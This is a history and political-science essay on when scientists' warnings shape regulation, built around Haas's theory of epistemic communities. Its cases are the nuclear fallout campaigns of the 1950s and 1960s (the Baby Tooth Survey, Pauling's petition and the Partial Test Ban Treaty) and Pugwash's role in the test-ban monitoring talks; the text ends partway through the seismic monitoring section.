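# When scientists side with public alarm against an industry, and when they are divided

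## What scientists can add to public alarm

Governments often regulate a technology because the public fears it. People feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s, damage to the ozone layer and gene splicing in the 1970s, and a warming climate from the late 1980s; many now fear artificial intelligence. Scientists gave warnings in all of these disputes, with very different results. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone. But greenhouse gas emissions kept rising through three decades of scientific reports to governments. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about what scientists contribute to such outcomes and how to determine it.

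A frightened public is large, but most of its members have little time for the matter and no standing on a technical question. Residents near a chemical plant can tell an official that they are afraid and that their children are ill, but they usually cannot say which compound is responsible, at what dose, or what limit would be safe. The companies on the other side are few, and each has a lot of money at stake. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each stand to gain a little. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology best. An official who wants to act has to answer the companies' engineers, sometimes in court, and often carries the burden of proof (the rule that sets which side must show what, and how firmly, before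 a regulator may act). Alarm brings votes and newspaper coverage, and scientists may be able to add a demonstrated cause and a remedy precise enough to write into law.

### Consensus, activism and epistemic communities

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among researchers with expertise on a question. Surveys, literature reviews or formal assessments can show it. Scientists can agree on the facts without agreeing on policy, as when toxicologists agree that a solvent causes cancer but disagree about whether to ban it. Scientist activism is public campaigning by scientists, such as petitions, open letters and testimony they volunteer. It does not require consensus, since a few dissenters can sign a letter as easily as the leaders of a field.

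In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined a tighter kind of group, the epistemic community, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy there. Its members share four things: values, which give them a reason to act; causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which measures would change it; tests of validity, or agreed criteria for weighing evidence; and a policy aim. Suppose a group of toxicologists is worried about the solvent. They believe that workers should not lose their health for the sake of a cheaper product (a value) and that exposure above a certain dose damages the liver (a causal belief). They accept animal experiments and long-term studies of workers as evidence, and give little weight to single anecdotes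 (tests of validity). They want a legal limit on exposure (a policy aim).

A group must have all four features to count as an epistemic community, because each feature distinguishes it from some other kind of group. Economists or physicists at large share methods and causal beliefs but no common political purpose, while campaigners share a purpose without necessarily agreeing on causes. Haas expected that if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works across 54 disciplines that cited Haas's essay, but reported that few of them checked for the four features. Most used the term for any group of experts who give policy advice. *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* classes the European Defence Agency and the EU's intelligence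 analysis centre as bodies of high-level experts that nevertheless fall outside the definition.

Haas's central claim is that expert groups matter most when governments are uncertain, meaning that officials lack adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge to predict what different measures would do. Ministers ordinarily know roughly who gains, who loses and which allies to call. After a shock, or when facing a new and technical problem, they may not know even where their own political interest lies, and their ministries' standard procedures may not fit. Officials then look for people who can explain what is happening.

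Uncertainty among officials helps experts, but it can work against them if they are uncertain too, or appear to be. Haas noted that officials may use estimates of risk to justify waiting and watching until somebody else can take the blame. An industry that wants delay therefore has good reason to make the experts look divided, and honest disagreement among them can slow a rule even without industry's help.

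### How expertise could change an outcome

Expert influence, where it exists, should leave traces at several points between a laboratory and a law.

Someone must first identify the harm, and many harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. The ozone layer, for example, lies seven to fifteen miles above the ground, according to Haas, where the public cannot measure it. Officials lack an account of the physical process and its likely consequences, which is different from the guesses politicians are used to making about other people's intentions. Measurements can confirm or reduce existing alarm, or cause alarm where there was none.

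A single result from one laboratory is easy to dismiss, so other researchers repeat the work, review committees examine it, and governments sometimes commission a scientific assessment, an official, collectively written review of what is known. After that, a company that disputes the finding is disputing a profession rather than one researcher. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) argues that listeners treat experts who speak with one voice as more legitimate, and that a group's internal cohesion largely determines how persuasive it can be. She offers this as a hypothesis for comparative research. She also expects that when several expert communities present conflicting evidence, each will find it harder to succeed.

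Scientists can also narrow the options, which is less visible and may matter more. Experts who understand the cause of a problem can say which remedies would fail, and officials stop considering those. Haas connected this with the economist Herbert Simon's finding that organisations usually settle for a policy that is good enough and rarely search for the best one. If officials choose from a short list, the people who draw it up share in the choice, even though the minister formally decides. This also helps to explain why, in the studies Cross collected, experts are more likely to persuade when they shape the terms of the first debate than when they try to sway the final decision.

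The finding has to reach somebody who can act on it, and there are two routes. On the inside route, scientists sit on advisory committees, brief diplomats or take posts in the agencies, and their views spread through the bureaucracy without much publicity. On the outside route, a scientific report makes the news. Haas allowed that such a report can itself create the shock that sends governments looking for advice, because it catches the attention of the public and policymakers at once and puts pressure on policymakers to act. Scientists and public alarm help each other most directly on this route, because the report gives people something definite to demand, and their demands make the report harder to ignore.

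The experts' influence may then outlast the alarm. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), which Haas wrote with Emanuel Adler as the conclusion to the same collection, describes how experts propose new policies, spread them between countries, and act as catalysts when governments choose among them. Their influence persists mainly through the institutions they help to create, such as a permanent panel or a treaty secretariat, where work on the experts' questions continues after newspapers stop covering the issue.

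### Objections

Each step in this account assumes that officials listen. The most obvious objection is that governments pick the experts who suit them. Haas partly conceded this, noting that officials sometimes seek advice to legitimise a policy they have already chosen, and can use the advice to spread the blame if the policy goes wrong. He added that experts brought in for such reasons may still move the policy towards their own goals. Dunlop's research on growth hormones for cattle strengthens the objection. Expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and the authorities on each side used their own experts to justify opposite policies. An observer who looked at only one side might easily have concluded that the science was settled.

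Governments can also design the advisory body to their liking. Haas himself came to see the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science) as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists who had pushed climate change up the agenda too fast, according to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a chapter from a book on the panel. But governments do not control all expert advice. Löblová's *Shadow expertise* studies alternative groups of expert advisers that formed in the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic during the COVID-19 pandemic.

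Another objection is that a scientific finding has no effect on policy until people interpret it. Löblová observes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (2018) that public health specialists tend to blame their own poor communication when officials ignore them, as if a good enough explanation would turn knowledge into policy. The political scientist Karen Litfin came to doubt this after studying the ozone treaty. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* recounts her argument that scientific knowledge, once produced, becomes a kind of common property that anyone can use to make a case. Power may then pass to what Litfin called knowledge brokers, the intermediaries who translate research for policymakers and decide what to stress. Many of the scientists she studied did not want to say what society should do about their results. If she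 is right, a historian who finds a research paper behind a law still has to ask who brought it to policymakers, and whether that person could have made an equally effective case from weaker science.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, goes further and questions the division between knowledge and politics that Haas's model depends on. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she uses the term co-production for the idea that the ways people know the world are inseparable from the ways they seek to organise and control it. Clark Miller's work on climate gives an example. Until the 1960s, "climate" mostly meant the long-run weather of a place. Scientists had to redescribe it as a single global system before anyone could treat it as a matter for international politics, and that redescription was as much a political change as a scientific one. On this view, it makes little sense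 to picture scientists finishing their work outside politics and then instructing governments.

Haas partly answered Jasanoff. He agreed that society shapes technical advice, and he claimed only that an epistemic community may be influential, not that it is necessarily correct. He denied that social pressure determines what all experts say, and gave the example of corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their conclusions on ozone against their company's immediate economic needs. The example shows that experts can resist an interest, but not how often they do, and Jasanoff's point concerns deeper assumptions than an employer's wishes. For the narrower question of whether scientists changed a particular rule, her argument is mainly a warning that the causes will be hard to separate, and that evidence that politics shaped the science does not rule out that the science shaped the rule.

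Even when experts agree, they can lose to power and money. Haas concluded from John Ikenberry's study of the post-war economic settlement that the distribution of power between states limits how far any expert network gets its way. He also acknowledged that earlier research on American regulation had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived. Cross expects persuasion to be harder where changing a policy is expensive. James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, argued that experts prevail by bargaining, as everyone else does, and that they must turn a natural coalition of people who agree with them into a winning one.

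Bargaining is especially risky for scientists. Cross holds that experts keep their authority only while their policy goals come solely from their knowledge, and climate scientists in the 1980s often refused to propose policies for fear of looking too close to politics. Scientists may have no effect if they stay out of a campaign, but if they join it they may lose the standing that made their support valuable. Public alarm eases this problem somewhat, because the public can form the coalition while scientists keep to the evidence.

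### Testing a case

None of this can be settled in general, so for each case we have to ask whether the rule would have been adopted without the scientists and what else could explain it.

Haas described a procedure he called straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members of the expert group and their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews, traces what they did, and shows their effect on officials at particular moments. The researcher then looks for credible outcomes that the experts' influence prevented, and for other explanations of what the officials did. The result is stronger if the researcher also compares countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the years before their involvement with the years after.

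Some rival explanations recur across cases. Voters may have been angry enough to force a rule without scientific help, or a visible disaster may have prompted it. Companies may have come to want regulation, perhaps because they had a substitute to sell or preferred one national standard to many local ones. A powerful government may have had strategic reasons of its own. The timing and content of the rule can help distinguish these explanations. If a law adopts a limit that only scientists had proposed, voters' anger may explain why there is a law, but it cannot explain that limit.

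William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis provide good evidence from outside environmental politics in their study of how services such as banking and insurance entered world trade talks. As Cross summarises their findings, governments at first did not discuss services as a form of trade and regarded liberalisation as risky. A community of specialists persuaded them otherwise, and its influence faded once they were convinced. Governments' interests do not easily explain this change, because governments had not yet recognised them. But this is a single case, and Cross complains that most of the research consists of single cases. Anthony Zito, who studied European policy on acid rain, admitted choosing a setting where he expected experts to do well, and a collection of successes cannot show how often expert agreement fails.

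Scientists' influence on a rule is *decisive* when the evidence indicates that no rule of similar strength would have come within roughly the same period without them, and rival explanations cannot account for the result by themselves. Their influence can be decisive without being sufficient. If a treaty needed both the scientists and a president who wanted it, each was decisive.

Scientists' influence is *contributory* when one can trace its effect on a rule's timing, content or public support, but a comparable rule would probably have come anyway. It is also contributory when there were several strong causes, any of which might have been enough. In those cases, asking what would have happened without the scientists is misleading, because removing any one cause changes little, so historians have to go by what the scientists demonstrably did.

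Where no rule followed, or the record does not connect the scientists to the rule, the verdict is *not shown*. The scientists may still have had an effect that nobody can document. Private advice leaves few records, and both the adviser and the official who took it may have reasons to exaggerate its influence or keep quiet about it.

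## Measuring a harm the public could not see: nuclear fallout

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Each explosion threw up radioactive debris, known as fallout, which came down later, often thousands of miles away. Most people first heard of it in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, proved nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. After that, people had good reason to fear fallout but could not tell how much of it had entered their bodies.

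### From the explosion to the tooth

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including strontium-90, a radioactive form of strontium. A large explosion pushes it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down onto soil and grass. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, plants absorb the two together. Cows eat the grass and pass some of the strontium into their milk, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. Half of it decays in 28 years. In bone it lies close to the marrow, where blood cells form, so scientists worried most about bone cancer and leukaemia.

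The same chemistry made the contamination measurable. Researchers could obtain human bone only from the dead, and living bone slowly replaces its minerals, which blurs the record. The crown of a tooth replaces almost none of its minerals once it has formed. A baby tooth's crown forms in the womb and in the first year or so of life, and the child sheds the tooth at about six or seven, so each shed tooth is a sample of what mother and baby were consuming several years earlier.

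Harold Rosenthal, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, related the strontium-90 in teeth to the strontium-90 in cow's milk in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. His formula was C<sub>T</sub> = K × C<sub>D</sub>, where C<sub>T</sub> is the amount of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the tooth crown, C<sub>D</sub> is the same ratio in cow's milk, and K is a constant for each kind of tooth.

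For a baby incisor, K has two parts. About 32 per cent of the crown forms before birth. The mother's whole diet has roughly 1.6 times the strontium ratio of milk, and the ratio in the fetus is about 18 per cent of the ratio in her diet, so this part contributes 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18, or 0.09. The other 68 per cent forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and its tissues take up strontium at about 0.8 of the milk ratio. That adds 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54, for a total of 0.63. Rosenthal had to estimate the 0.8, so the formula is approximate, but it fitted his measurements both as fallout rose and as it fell. Anyone with records of local milk could use it to estimate what children had absorbed.

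### The Baby Tooth Survey

When the US Public Health Service tested milk from five areas for strontium-90, St. Louis had the highest levels, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*. In the spring of 1958, a group of residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information to explain the facts about radiation to the public. Its 185 charter members included 36 doctors and a dozen clergy, and slightly more than half were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The Washington University scientists who had raised the alarm included the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, who had worked on the wartime bomb project.

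The idea of using teeth came from the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who proposed a worldwide census of baby teeth in *Nature* in August 1958. The Committee for Nuclear Information began its own survey that December, directed by the physician Louise Reiss. Volunteers, most of them women, put collection forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and children's television programmes promoted the survey. In the spring of 1960 the volunteers gathered 10,000 teeth in one month, according to the committee's booklet from the time, *Baby Tooth Survey*. Each child who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I gave my tooth to science".

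Volunteers numbered each tooth and matched it to a card with the child's details, and dentists examined it for decay and fillings. A single tooth held too little strontium for an accurate reading, so the researchers pooled teeth of the same type from children with similar birth dates, home areas and infant feeding. Laboratory staff crushed each pool to powder, dissolved it and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey made the first measurements, and Washington University's dental school took over when its own laboratory opened in 1961.

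*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) reported on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Reiss found that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bone. By the time the grants ended in 1970, the survey's researchers had collected about 320,000 teeth, and they never tested some 100,000 of them.

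The table gives average levels in incisors from St. Louis, in picocuries per gram of calcium. (A picocurie is an amount in which about two atoms decay each minute.)

| Child's date of birth | Strontium-90 level | Year the child turned six | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1951 | 0.188 | 1957 | Reiss |
| Second half of 1954 | 0.588 | 1960 | Reiss |
| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962 | Rosenthal |
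| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963 | Rosenthal |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964 | Rosenthal |
| Around the end of 1963 | 10.6 | 1969 | Rosenthal |

Findings from elsewhere make it hard to attribute the strontium-90 in children's teeth to anything but the tests. In *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland*, Rytomaa found that levels in two of three areas rose for children born from 1952 to 1958, stayed flat for those born from 1959 to 1961, and rose sharply for those born in 1962 and 1963. The flat years match a pause in testing that the three nuclear powers began in late 1958 and the Soviet Union ended in September 1961.

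The survey measured exposure, so it could not show that anyone had fallen ill. Cancers may take decades to appear, and the researchers did not follow the donors' health. Yvonne Logan, who ran the collection in the early 1960s, recalled that the committee had wanted a follow-up after 10 to 15 years, but that the difficulty of testing single teeth had prevented it. After a decade of measurements, Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown.

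Later research has only partly filled the gap. After Washington University staff found the untested teeth in 2001, a small research group measured incisors from 20 male donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50. These held more than twice as much strontium-90 as incisors from 40 healthy donors. Alvarez and Mangano (2021) describe this result in *I gave my baby tooth to science* and acknowledge that nobody has tried to replicate it. Joseph Mangano also co-wrote the original study. Twenty deaths are too few to be conclusive. Government scientists have instead estimated illness from calculated doses. In 2001, a study by two federal health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

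### Pauling's appeal

Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, did not wait for such evidence. In May 1957, after a speech at Washington University, he drafted an appeal with Commoner and Condon for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 2,000 American scientists replied in support within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and Pauling published the appeal on 3 June. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "to be out of their own field of competence".

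Pauling then sought signatures abroad. He submitted the petition to the United Nations on 13 January 1958 on behalf of himself and 9,234 other scientists, according to the catalogue of Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013*. (The National Library of Medicine gives the date as 15 January.) He later received the 1962 Nobel Peace Prize for this campaign.

Opponents attacked Linus Pauling's loyalty as well as his science. The day after he published the American appeal, the *Indianapolis Times* called him a "Red Fronter", and within the week newspapers reported that a Senate committee would question him about Communist links. The FBI watched him closely, and the State Department at one point denied him a passport. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures, and he refused to give them.

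Eisenhower's complaint had some force, because most signatories of a petition by thousands of scientists will not be specialists in radiation biology. The *Los Angeles Mirror News* reported on 3 June 1957 that other scientists had rejected Pauling's plea. A scientific panel advising the government had concluded that people received more radiation from natural sources and medical X-rays than from the tests. But the physical facts about strontium-90 were not in dispute. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, had itself measured rising levels of it in soil and food.

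### Did the scientists disagree about facts or about acceptable risk?

On 20 February 1958 Pauling debated the physicist Edward Teller on a San Francisco television station. Teller had championed the hydrogen bomb and wanted testing to continue. Pauling estimated that tests at the current rate would give 15,000 children a year a disease-causing genetic mutation, and said that fallout also harmed people already living. Teller answered that nobody had proved with decent statistics that small amounts of radioactivity cause cancer or leukaemia. He said small doses might be harmful, harmless or even helpful.

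Part of this was a factual disagreement that nobody could then resolve, because data on people who had received high doses did not settle what very low doses do. If harm is proportional to dose even at very low levels, a tiny dose spread over the whole world still kills some people. If there is a threshold below which radiation does nothing, fallout might kill nobody far from the test sites. The Public Health Service assumed a threshold and reassured St. Louis that a lifetime of drinking its milk would give a person only about a quarter of the safe limit. Many physicists thought the evidence for a threshold was weak. Radiation protection has since largely adopted the proportional model, as The Appendix notes, although Burr and Montford say that debate about low doses continues.

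Much of the apparent disagreement between Teller and Pauling came from describing the harm in different ways. In a *Life* magazine article and a book, Teller and his colleague Albert Latter compared the danger to an individual with that of being an ounce overweight, while Pauling counted the victims. If his figure of 15,000 children was for the whole world, where roughly 100 million babies were born each year, it implied a risk of about one in 7,000 for each child. Somebody could accept both descriptions and still not know whether to stop testing. Pauling also estimated that the tests held up to 1958 would eventually produce about a million seriously defective children and two million deaths before or soon after birth. This larger estimate depends on adding up very small risks over generations, and later American studies of cancer deaths neither confirm nor refute it.

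They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Teller wanted clear statistics of harm before the United States gave up tests he thought essential to its defence. Pauling thought a credible estimate of harm was enough, because the people who bore the risk had not agreed to it. As the debate went on, both men turned from radiation to other arguments. Teller, who had left Europe to escape the Nazis, spoke of Hungary under Soviet rule and said he valued freedom above peace. Pauling warned that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons if testing continued. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate* concludes that the science had become secondary by the end, and that Teller was more persuasive on camera.

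The philosopher Sidney Hook agreed with Teller and took the argument further. He called the effects of fallout part of the "tragic costs of freedom", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. Someone who holds that view can accept Pauling's numbers and still support the tests, so better measurements would not change his mind.

### An opponent with the powers of a state

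The opponent in this dispute was a government weapons programme, and unlike a private company, the AEC could make its research a state secret. In the early 1950s its Project Sunshine secretly collected more than 1,500 human tissue samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The AEC publicly denied that the tests damaged health while its internal studies were raising questions about strontium-90 in food. The St. Louis committee gave the public an independent measurement of contamination that others had already discovered.

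No regulator above the weapons programme could order it to show that tests were safe. The Atomic Energy Commission conducted the tests and also supplied much of the information about their effects. It could respond to claims of harm by appealing to national survival, which is harder to reject than a company's appeal to profit.

Campaigners who could not prove that fallout had made people ill could still make testing politically damaging, because governments are divided and have to care about opinion at home and abroad. The Public Health Service, which had reassured St. Louis about its milk, also paid for the tooth laboratory with a grant of $197,454. Eisenhower worried as early as May 1954 that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked in April 1958 whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United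 States", and feared losing allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain.

### What produced the treaty?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Popular histories often give the Baby Tooth Survey much of the credit for the treaty. The Appendix, for instance, credits the committee's work with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign, and Alvarez and Mangano write that the survey played "a key role".

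Some of these claims don't fit the dates. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing, but he announced that decision on 22 August 1958, four months before the survey began. The most dramatic result, that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, came years after the treaty, because the younger children still had their baby teeth when Kennedy signed it. In 1963 the survey had clear evidence of a rise among children born in the 1950s, and anyone could infer the levels in younger children from the strontium-90 in milk.

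There is little direct evidence about Kennedy. Alvarez and Mangano report that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the results and discussed them with him. They also quote the well-known story of Kennedy looking out of the window in silence after hearing that fallout came down in the rain, but it includes nothing about teeth. The claim that he telephoned Louise Reiss about her research rests on her son's recollections.

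Pauling's campaign came early enough to affect the 1958 pause in testing, and it added to the international pressure that worried Dulles. The Soviet Union also put pressure on Washington by announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its own tests, and Eisenhower's scientific advisers argued that a ban would leave the United States ahead. Earlier that month, Eisenhower was still offering to make testing cleaner rather than end it. He announced in *The President's News Conference* (1958) that the United States would invite scientific observers chosen by the United Nations to watch a test designed to produce less fallout.

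The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the two superpowers exploded more than 200 devices by the end of 1962. In *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Hamblin (2013) takes this rush as proof of the "tiny impact" of scientific arguments about health. In his view, governments responded to the political problem the fallout controversy caused them, and never had to decide whether the harm itself justified stopping. The rush does show that health concerns did not restrain them in the short run. It is weaker evidence of why they later agreed to stop, since governments that expect a ban have a reason to finish their tests first.

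By then they had strong motives unrelated to fallout. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to hinder China. Soviet leaders worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and made both more eager for an agreement. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Glenn Seaborg, who headed the AEC under Kennedy, recalled that the crisis left him more devoted to arms control than any other president Seaborg had known.

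These motives explain why the leaders wanted a test ban, but not why they settled for one that still allowed underground testing. Kennedy's advisers were unsure that such a ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One reason is that the two sides could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, while tests elsewhere were easier to detect. The military could also accept a partial ban. John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, had proposed one in January 1959, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the administration met their demands on continued testing. According to Arms Control Wonk, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to agree once his scientists had shown that they could improve weapons by testing underground.

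Public fear of fallout also helps explain the partial test ban. The ban let the arms race continue underground, but it was still worth announcing because it removed the danger that people had been protesting about. One of the treaty's stated aims was to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Without the fallout controversy, it is hard to see why politicians would have found a partial ban so attractive. But the public had learned about fallout from the Bravo accident, government measurements and many scientists, so this does not show that Pauling or the tooth survey was indispensable.

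Scientists had a more traceable effect on the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. Eric Reiss, Louise Reiss's husband and also a physician, testified in August 1963 about the build-up of fallout in people. Commoner, an organiser of the campaign, recalled more than 30 years later that parents besieged senators with letters, and that the senators were impressed that the writers could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. Kennedy used the same fears when he presented the treaty to the public, warning of children and grandchildren with "cancer in their bones". He also courted doubtful Republicans, and the Joint Chiefs' support neutralised opposition that could have defeated the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19. Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's wide public support to years of campaigning by anti-nuclear activists and to the White House's own efforts.

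Scientists helped turn a general fear of the bomb into a specific demand to stop contaminating food, and that demand affected the treaty's wording, its public support and probably its scope. The record does not show that the tooth survey changed Kennedy's mind, and the survey is unlikely to have decided the Senate vote, which had a margin of 61.

Public interest faded quickly once the treaty was in force. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, compared with 16 per cent in 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and the strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell by about half between 1964 and 1967.

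## Private advice to governments: Pugwash and the test-ban talks

In the three decades after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Yet Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). One obstacle was uncertainty over whether distant instruments could tell a secret underground explosion from an earthquake, which petitions like Pauling's could not settle. Scientists worked on this question mostly out of public view, some in official delegations and others at private conferences where they represented only themselves.

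### The Manifesto and the Pugwash meetings

The private conferences grew out of the alarm over the Bravo test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat met the philosopher Bertrand Russell through a BBC programme about the hydrogen bomb, as Rotblat (1998) recalled. On 9 July 1955 Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, including Rotblat and Pauling, said they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". They asked scientists to meet and assess the dangers of the new weapons.

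Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist, offered his lodge in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born, and the conferences took the village's name. According to *What is Pugwash?*, a short history by ISYP, the movement's student branch, twenty-two scientists came in July 1957 from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and other countries. They included the secretary general of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and, from the United States, Leo Szilard, a leading figure in the wartime bomb project who had been proposing such a meeting since 1945.

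The participants divided into three committees, on the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibility of scientists. They acknowledged in their *Statement of International Meeting* that their politics were as diverse as other people's, which made it hard to agree on anything controversial, but they did not have to agree. They attended as individuals, met in private and followed agreed limits on what they said publicly about the discussions, so a Soviet scientist could consider an idea that his government had rejected without appearing to endorse it. In *The First Pugwash*, drafted a few weeks after the meeting, Szilard (1987) particularly valued the informal talks, where a listener could respond with just a frown or a smile.

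### How ideas travelled

Donald Brennan, an arms-control specialist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote notes on such conversations after two Pugwash conferences in 1962. Brennan (1963), *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, describes a lunch with a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, which Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, joined for a time. Talensky said a friend who commanded a division might fire his nuclear weapons without permission if he faced defeat. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open.

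Talensky did not seem interested. Neither did the physicist Igor Tamm or Vasily Emelyanov, who had recently run the Soviet atomic energy committee and apparently knew Khrushchev. But another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, studied Brennan's sketch for about half a minute and objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target. He put the sketch in his pocket, and Brennan had no doubt that he would take the idea home, though Brennan could not know what happened to it there.

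Ideas and messages also travelled west. Talensky told the Americans that Soviet planners had taken American theories about mobile missiles very seriously. Brennan thought this was probably true, but he also suspected that Talensky had said it so that it would reach American officials.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that these contacts changed Soviet policy. The book follows scientists and physicians from Khrushchev's decisions on the test ban to Mikhail Gorbachev's in the 1980s. According to Abrams's review (2001), Evangelista argued that officials on both sides tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, but the scientists' personal credibility won them a hearing. The clearest cases involve scientists who already had a leader's trust. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who halted Soviet tests in August 1985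 (*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, Physics Today). Evidence for the earlier years is thinner. Evangelista said in a 1994 conversation that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy).

### Explosion or earthquake?

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. In 1958 experts accepted only one way of telling the two apart, which was the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move up, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. Background noise can hide this first movement when the event is small or distant, so identifying small explosions requires many stations.

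Scientists had very little evidence, because the United States had carried out only one fully contained underground explosion, the Rainier test of September 1957, which yielded 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.) In April 1958 an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe nevertheless concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of one or two kilotons.

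Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 stations. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed raising the threshold to five kilotons, which would need 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, and both sides accepted this compromise. Between 20 and 100 events a year above the threshold would remain unidentified and require site inspections.

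According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the Central Intelligence Agency, the Soviet Union would have had to accept 15 to 20 foreign-staffed posts of 30 or more people each. Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade, but Scoville reported that every Western representative he asked had changed his mind. He predicted that the Soviet government would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating, and in September 1961 it openly resumed testing.

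### New data and the big hole

The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, had produced weaker signals than expected. This meant the Geneva network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons.

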